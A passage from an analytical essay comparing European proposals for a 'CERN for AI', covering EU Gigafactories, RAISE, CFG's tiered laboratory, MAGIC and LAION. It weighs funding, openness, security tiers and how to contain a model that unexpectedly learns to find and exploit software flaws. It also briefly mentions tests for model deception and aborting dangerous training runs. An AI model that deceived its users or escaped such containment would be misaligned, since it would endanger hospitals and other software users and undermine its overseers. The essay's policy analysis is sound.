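National governments have been cautious too. By the end of July, 18 of the 27 member states had pledged about €3 billion in total and the other nine had pledged nothing, according to Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*, which draws on Politico. The Dutch government wrote in March that its budget had no room for the commitment. The pledges are more than enough to match the EU's €1 billion for phase one, but not the full €5 billion.

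The programme is running late. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories* gave February 2026 as the earliest date for the call, which opened in July with a deadline of 12 November. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now gives deadlines of 3 December 2026 for the large sites and 4 February 2027 for the medium ones, the latter to give governments time to finish their budget procedures. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports a further extension for the large sites, to 30 December. The Commission still expects to choose the winners in early 2027 and wants each site running within 18 months of signing. If the Polish average of 49 months is typical, only consortia that already have land, permits and a grid connection could meet that target.

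Some bidders have also begun to doubt the business model. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays interviews by another outlet, lists three complaints:

- Very few European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models.
- Public money pays for chips, but not for buildings, staff, software or electricity.
- The sites must divide their computing power equally between training models and running them, while customers want about 30% for training and 70% for running.

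The bidders have an interest in complaining, since better terms would make them money, but they are still pursuing bids. Telefónica is part of a Spanish bid with the government and Banco Santander. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* reports that Telia and Nokia want to spread one Gigafactory over Finland, Sweden, Estonia and Latvia, while Deutsche Telekom remains wary of the economics. The Nordic plan would make good use of local electricity, but it would create the kind of scattered system that the Centre considers inefficient for training large models.

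If the third complaint is accurate, the Gigafactories may mainly run models that others trained. They would still help with one weakness of LAION's proposal, since a town council with an open model would have somewhere in Europe to run it. But European customers could run an American or Chinese open model there just as easily as a European one. The chips will also remain American, as Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*. Leicht would threaten the United States to secure a supply, but the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm as part of its follow-up to a trade deal.

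The third programme is RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, which the Commission started as a pilot in November 2025. Breizh-info's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) puts the programme's budget at €107 million initially and more than €3 billion a year by 2028. The larger figure may include other EU research funding.

RAISE has no laboratory of its own. According to EGI's *RAISE Hub* (2026), it launched an online hub on 15 October 2026, where researchers can find data, computing power and expertise in one place. The Commission launched the RAISE pledging scheme at a summit in Dublin the same day. The Brussels Times reports that Nvidia, Google DeepMind, Mistral and the Novo Nordisk Foundation were among the first to join. Members can contribute money, software licences, training or access to their models. These contributions may be very useful to a chemist who needs a better model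 next month, but they also make European science more familiar with the products of companies like Google, which is close to the opposite of what LAION and CAIRNE wanted.

### Whether any of this is a CERN

Hoos and Irgens of CAIRNE say the Commission has described initiatives such as the Gigafactories and its AI-in-science plans as "akin to a CERN for AI". They call this "playing with words" and dismiss the science plans as largely a bundle of calls for research proposals. The table compares each programme with the six features they credit for CERN's success.

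| Feature | AI Factories | AI Gigafactories | RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | No, EU law | No, EU law and contracts | No, a Commission initiative |
| Independence and public money only | Partly: mainly public money, but the EU helps run them | No: companies lead them and pay about two-thirds | No: the Commission runs it and companies contribute |
| A scientific and a political delegate from each country | No | No | None announced |
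| Large, stable funding | Smaller sums, tied to EU budget periods | Large on paper, but firm only for phase one | Small at first, with yearly reviews of the pledges |
| One central place | No, 19 sites | No, up to seven, and some bidders would split theirs | No, an online hub |
| Visiting scientists who return home | Partly: training and support, but no central laboratory | No, users buy computing time | Partly: companies may offer fellowships |

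Hoos and Irgens are right that none of the three programmes is a CERN. None has a treaty or a central laboratory, and none fully meets any of the six conditions. EFAI, the new seven-country laboratory, is at least meant to do its own research, but its private partners would make it fail the test of independence.

The Commission could answer that it is trying to solve a different problem. The EU relies on other countries for more than 80% of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. The Commission wants start-ups, universities and public authorities to be able to train and run AI on European machines, and it uses public money to reduce the investment risk for companies. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches AI Gigafactories call* (2026) describes the Gigafactories as "led by industry" and service-oriented.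 Users who want affordable computing power quickly have little reason to care whether the provider was set up by treaty.

This is a reasonable defence of the programmes, but it does not justify the name or address the missing laboratory. The Gigafactories would give Europe hundreds of thousands of chips, but no team to build a public model with them. The Commission is in effect relying on companies and researchers to do that themselves once they have the machines. The bidders' doubts about demand suggest that few companies or researchers plan to.

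Events in 2026 seem to strengthen CAIRNE's case for stable funding. Bidders for the Gigafactories have to plan around an EU budget that doesn't exist yet, and the EU had to postpone a deadline while governments settled their own budgets. Members of a treaty organisation like CERN would have committed to paying for much longer.

But CAIRNE wants only public funding, which would make the money much harder to raise because it would rule out the €20 billion that the Commission hopes to get from private investors. The moonshot CAIRNE proposed with euRobotics needs €16.7 billion a year from governments. So far, 18 governments have promised the Gigafactories about €3 billion in total, which would fund the moonshot for a little over two months.

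## Whether one institution could serve both purposes

Governments that have so far promised a few billion euros are unlikely to pay for two large laboratories, so a single laboratory serving both purposes is appealing. The table lists what each purpose would require.

| Requirement | Public-interest lab | Safety-motivated joint project | Can one institution meet both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public money | Keeps companies from controlling the laboratory | Reduces the pressure to sell models early | Yes |
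| Independence from companies | Its main purpose | Lets staff judge companies' models fairly | Yes |
| Safety research | Open to everyone | Open unless it would strengthen dangerous models | Mostly |
| Computing power | Available to many outside users | Isolated machines for vetted staff | Only with separate machines |
| Weights | Open | Secret | Only by treating models differently |
| Researchers | Visitors from many countries | A small, vetted team | Only by keeping the groups apart |
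| Pace | Fast enough to catch up | Slow enough to stop if a model looks dangerous | Partly |
| Other developers | Adds one more | In MAGIC's case, bans all the others | No |

### What fits together and what doesn't

Public funding suits both purposes. Chatham House points out that CERN is better protected from political pressure than any national laboratory, because it has the legal immunities of an intergovernmental organisation and gets its money directly from governments. An AI laboratory with the same protection could publish an embarrassing finding about a company's model, or refuse a minister's request for an early release.

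Both camps also have reasons to want independence from companies, but few plans require it. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) blueprint, by Petropoulos and colleagues, lists "deep private sector integration" among its requirements, and MacAskill would hire a company to build the models. CFG itself warned in 2024 that partner companies might sacrifice trustworthiness for speed. Advocates of either kind of laboratory could support a rule that companies may contribute money and advice but not set deadlines.

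Some safety research is easy to share. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of an international meeting of scientists, argues that certain safety advances give a competitor very little advantage, and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. A test for whether a model deceives its users might be an example, and a laboratory could publish it even if it kept all its models secret.

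The comparison works less well for research that changes how developers build models, such as the safer designs that MAGIC would vet before sharing. For example, a model that reasons more reliably is safer for a hospital to use but also more useful to a criminal.

Both kinds of laboratory need a lot of chips, but they can't easily share them. A researcher in another city can't use a machine with no internet connection, so the machine would sit idle whenever the secure team didn't need it, unless outside researchers came to the building and passed security checks. A combined laboratory would have to buy some separate machines from the start.

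Speed and willingness to stop are easier to combine in a laboratory with several projects. If it has only one, stopping leaves everyone idle. The Centre for Future Generations suggests three to ten research programmes, so the laboratory could halt one and move its staff to the others. This wouldn't help if the danger came from something common to all large models. It also wouldn't remove the political pressure. Petropoulos and colleagues want the laboratory to improve Europe's competitiveness "from day one", so its leaders would find a year-long pause hard to explain.

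How an institution is organized internally cannot settle whether other developers may continue. At most, governments could start with an ordinary laboratory and give it an exclusive mandate later, much as Belfield proposes that his partnership take over the remaining frontier projects at a late stage. By then, a public-interest lab would have helped others enter the field by publishing models and training visitors, and its new mandate would exclude them.

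### CFG's two tracks

Petropoulos and colleagues have the most developed plan for combining openness with secrecy. They would divide the work between two tracks, and they compare the result to a building with public areas and secure zones.

The distributed track would follow ARPA (now DARPA), the American defence research agency that created the forerunner of the internet. An ARPA Programme Director gets a budget and unusual freedom to assemble partners from universities and companies. The in-house track would follow the focused research organisation, a newer type of institution in which a full-time team works together on one problem.

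A programme would begin like this:

1. A candidate for Programme Director proposes a problem to work on.
2. The candidate spends three months refining the plan with a panel of independent experts, who then recommend whether to go ahead.
3. If the laboratory's leaders approve the programme, they place it in the lower or upper security tier.
4. The programme joins a track. Upper-tier programmes would almost always be in-house, while lower-tier ones would usually be distributed, unless the problem needed a close team.

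It would then run for five to seven years, with outside reviews at agreed checkpoints. The Centre for Future Generations described the tiers in its 2024 report, using RAND's security levels.

| | Lower tier | Upper tier |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Studying how models work; many practical applications | Models that pass a risk threshold; some defensive work, such as automated cybersecurity |
| Outside partners | Many | Very few |
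| Attackers it should usually stop | Professionals with around $10,000 to spend | Criminal gangs and, at its higher setting, most standard operations by leading state hackers, with around $10 million |

The division has a political advantage because distributed programmes can spend money in many member countries, even though secure work needs a central site. A government that lost the competition to host that site could still show that a university at home was getting funding and computers.

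Even the upper tier would not stop the most serious attacks, in which a leading state makes the theft a top priority and spends about $1 billion. The Centre accepts that the laboratory might need a higher security level later. But a laboratory that cost over €30 billion could attract such an attack fairly early, especially if it built a frontier model.

Petropoulos and colleagues would also reserve at least 25% of spending on computing and on staff for foundational research, because they expect money to shift towards work with quick results otherwise. On the Centre's figures, 25% would be equivalent to 750 staff and 100,000 chips, which is the minimum number of chips LAION wanted for its whole facility.

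This is a generous amount but a modest share, because the laboratory would have four areas of work (foundational research, scaling up, applications and hardware) and 25% only guarantees foundational research an equal part. That share isn't reserved for safety either. Better reasoning counts as foundational, so the laboratory could meet the target by making its models more capable while doing very little to find out when they become dangerous.

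There is also no minimum for open work, so the laboratory could keep to the 25% rule while moving most of its programmes into the upper tier. Public-interest advocates would benefit from asking for a second minimum, perhaps a share of computing power reserved for lower-tier programmes.

### Who classifies a programme

The laboratory's leaders would choose each programme's tier before the programme had produced anything. This is reasonable for a programme that sets out to study cyberattacks, but a general-purpose model may turn out to have abilities nobody planned.

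The leadership would have five directors, including one for security, but the Executive Director could overrule and dismiss the other four. The Director of Security could therefore object to a decision but not block it. The panel of experts would be independent, but the Director of Research would choose its members.

There would be pressure to put programmes in the lower tier because universities want to take part, researchers want to publish, and member countries want money spent at home. There would also be pressure in the opposite direction, because companies that fund a programme may get part of the intellectual property, which is worth more if competitors can't see it, and because secrecy makes failures easier to hide.

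The balance would probably shift towards secrecy over time. If the risk thresholds stayed the same while models improved, more new models would exceed them each year. Eventually all the laboratory's best models might be in the upper tier, leaving the public with small models, datasets and research tools. These would still be useful, but they would do little to make a school or ministry less dependent on a few companies.

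A lower-tier programme that became dangerous would be harder to deal with. By the Centre's definition, a model that passed a risk threshold would belong in the upper tier, but Petropoulos and colleagues don't describe how to move a programme that is already running. If universities in Delft, Turin and Montreal had copies of the model, the laboratory would have to get all three to delete their copies and then check that they had done so. It could not order the researchers to keep quiet or join an in-house team, because they would work for their universities.

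The Programme Director would also have little reason to look for dangers, since reporting one could mean losing most of the partners. Somebody outside the programme should therefore run the tests, at the agreed checkpoints and whenever a model became much larger. Before sharing anything, the laboratory could also reserve the right in its contracts to freeze or recover copies.

The Euratom Treaty of 1957, under which six European countries agreed to cooperate on civilian nuclear energy, has a useful rule for sensitive research. If the Commission believes that releasing information could harm a member's defence interests, it classifies the information provisionally and tells the members at once. They have three months to ask for a different classification, and the strictest one requested applies.

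An AI laboratory could copy the provisional step, which would let it act on the first day and debate the decision afterwards. Letting the strictest request win would be riskier with more than 30 members, because any one of them could close a programme the others wanted to keep open. It would be better for the members to vote on whether to reopen the programme.

### What Bengio and Hoos both signed

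The bridge powers blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues gives some idea of how much the two camps can agree on, because people from both co-wrote it. Hoos of CAIRNE supported LAION's letter in defence of open-source AI. Bengio signed the 2023 call for a pause that LAION's petition opposed, and another co-author works at the Future of Life Institute, which published that call.

Abecassis and colleagues argue that mid-sized countries should build frontier models together and that the partnership should commit to responsible development. This commitment is partly a recruitment strategy. They think many leading researchers dislike AI companies' secrecy and lack of accountability, and would prefer to work somewhere more transparent and democratic. They also note that the partnership would not have to chase short-term profits, so it could put more effort into trustworthiness.

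Under the blueprint, the founding members would decide how open to be. They could license the models, run them centrally, publish them or combine these options. The blueprint assumes licensing only for illustration. Members would regularly share research findings and would need an agreement on how to share industrial secrets. This arrangement would be more open than a company but much less open than LAION's facility, since outsiders might get nothing they could keep.

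They argue that other countries can't rely on open models from companies in the leading countries, because they expect security agencies there to stop the companies from publishing weights once the models become dangerous enough. But the partnership's members have security agencies too, and these would probably object to the partnership publishing an equally dangerous model, which could limit its openness further.

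Abecassis and colleagues also think a partnership would spread technology more widely than a single country would, because members with different interests would find it hard to agree to withhold it. That would help people who want broad access, but it is a serious problem for those worried about a catastrophe, because the same disagreements could prevent the partnership from holding back a dangerous model.

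The blueprint doesn't cover when the partnership should stop training a model, or who could order it to. It emphasises quick decisions and warns that the opportunity to catch up is closing. A short paper meant to persuade governments need not contain a full safety policy, and Bengio may well expect one to follow. But governments would be joining to get a frontier model, so they would probably accept a rule on stopping more readily before paying for the training run than halfway through it.

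### A model that finds software flaws

Suppose a laboratory trains a general-purpose model that is good at writing code. Tests show that it can find unknown flaws in software that hospitals and power companies use, and can write programs to exploit them. The software's makers could use the same ability to find and fix the flaws before anyone exploits them.

At LAION's facility, the consequences would depend largely on who first noticed that a model could find software flaws. If outsiders discovered this after the weights were public, software makers and criminals would start using the model to look for flaws at about the same time. A hospital that takes months to install updates would be vulnerable to attack in the meantime.

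If the staff noticed before publication, they could send the model to one of the secured safety laboratories that Schuhmann and colleagues proposed. LAION's test of "broad scientific consensus" might work fairly well here, since experts can check whether an attack program works. The safety laboratory could run the model on widely used software and report any flaws to the makers. However, its staff would have to break LAION's rule on public results by keeping the flaws secret until the makers had fixed them, because a published list would be very helpful to criminals. Work on the next model would presumably continue, because Schuhmann and colleagues oppose slowing research down.

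In CFG's laboratory, a programme on cyberattacks would probably be in the upper tier from the start. A lower-tier coding project whose model unexpectedly learns to carry out cyberattacks is a harder case. Several universities might have copies of the model, with security designed to stop an attacker with about $10,000. A tool for breaking into hospitals would be worth far more than that to a criminal gang, so the laboratory would have to recover the copies within days.

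The laboratory would be better prepared for the next step. The Centre for Future Generations wants it to have an upper-tier unit called RAID (Risk Assessment, Information sharing and Disclosure). RAID would assess the new ability, warn national authorities and send cybersecurity findings to the EU's cybersecurity agency. It would also take reports about other developers' models. To encourage companies to report problems, it would be independent of the regulators who might punish them. Once the immediate danger was under control, the laboratory could offer software makers access to the model through its own servers.

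The MAGIC facility would contain the model best. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that its staff abort the training run if they see signs of danger. With no internet connection and no copies outside the facility, the model could not attack a hospital.

But the flaws would still be in the hospitals' software, and somebody else might find them. MAGIC could send the software's makers a list of the flaws without revealing anything about the model, but Hausenloy and colleagues don't describe a procedure for this, and everything that leaves the facility has to pass a check. If the United States and China ran MAGIC together, both countries' intelligence agencies would want to see the list before anyone fixed the flaws. Each side might suspect the other of removing the most useful flaws from the list.

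It's also unclear when MAGIC could resume training. It would wait for evidence that its models were safe, but even a model that always did what its users asked could help a criminal find flaws. Hausenloy and colleagues recognise that people could misuse a safely designed system, which is one reason they want such strict security. They don't try to solve misuse of models trained below MAGIC's compute limit. If a developer built a model with the same ability below that limit, MAGIC's secrecy would not protect anyone.

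The best arrangement for the hospitals would combine MAGIC's isolation with RAID's warnings, and withhold the open weights that LAION proposes, at least until most users had installed the updates. An organisation that wanted to publish its best models immediately could not do this, however good its safety laboratory was.

### An open laboratory and a secure one

Governments could instead create two institutions, much as they did for nuclear science in the 1950s. CERN opened in 1954 to do research it could publish. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear technology and check that countries did not divert it to weapons. Euratom began work in 1958, with its own research programme, inspectors and secrecy rules.

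In *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (2025), the physicist John Ellis writes that avoiding any association with military research was a key reason why CERN could become a global centre. CERN does work with some institutions that also do military research, but Ellis asks what would happen to its partnership with DESY, a German physics laboratory, if DESY began to accept research with both civilian and military uses. An AI laboratory's partners could ask the same question if it had a secret cybersecurity programme, even if most of its work was open.

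The comparison with CERN is limited because governments researched nuclear weapons in national laboratories, in a field well away from CERN's. The same AI model can help both a hospital and someone attacking it, so the open laboratory might produce something dangerous while working within its own field. Staff would then have to hand the model to a different organisation, perhaps with different members, which would be harder than moving it between tiers of a single institution.

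The IAEA and Euratom also were not secure laboratories for the most dangerous work. The nearest precedent for MAGIC is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan.

Separate institutions also duplicate work. IAEA and Euratom inspectors checked many of the same European nuclear plants, and in 1992 the two organisations agreed to share more of the work. Euratom also struggled with its joint research, because by the 1960s its larger members preferred to develop their own reactors.

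In AI, the duplicated machines would be much more expensive. Suppose governments built CFG's laboratory as the secure one and added an open laboratory with 100,000 chips and 750 staff. At CFG's prices, the chips and buildings would cost about €6.1 billion and the staff €1.1 billion over three years. Excluding electricity, that would add 23% to CFG's €31.5 billion budget for the secure laboratory. Governments could instead take the 100,000 chips from the secure laboratory, but a training run using all of that laboratory's remaining chips would take a third longer.

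The true extra cost might be lower, because a combined laboratory would need some separate machines anyway. Staffing could be a bigger problem, since few people have managed a large training run and both laboratories would want to hire them. Separation would also reduce useful contact between the laboratories. Petropoulos and colleagues want a large team of "Systems Engineers" to carry ideas between programmes, and report that DARPA spent 7–9% of its research budget on such people in 2017. These engineers would need security clearance and could tell the open laboratory very little of what they had learned in the other.

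A cheaper option is to make the second institution an inspectorate, which would need enough computing power to test models but not to train them. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that an auditing body similar to the IAEA could work alongside MAGIC, and Chatham House thinks a CERN for AI could complement other international bodies. Inspectors could decide when one of the open laboratory's models was too dangerous to publish, so that the laboratory's leaders would not be judging their own work. But the inspectors would not develop the safer designs MAGIC is meant to look for.

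If the secure laboratory also had an exclusive mandate, the compute limit would determine what the open one could build. At the chip speed assumed earlier, LAION's 100,000 chips would reach MAGIC's limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than six hours. The open laboratory could train four models of that size a day, but never a frontier model. Under the limit of 10^27 FLOP in MacAskill's sketch, it could train one model for about seven and a half months before it needed permission. Each time governments lowered the limit to keep up with better algorithms, they would further restrict what the open laboratory could build.
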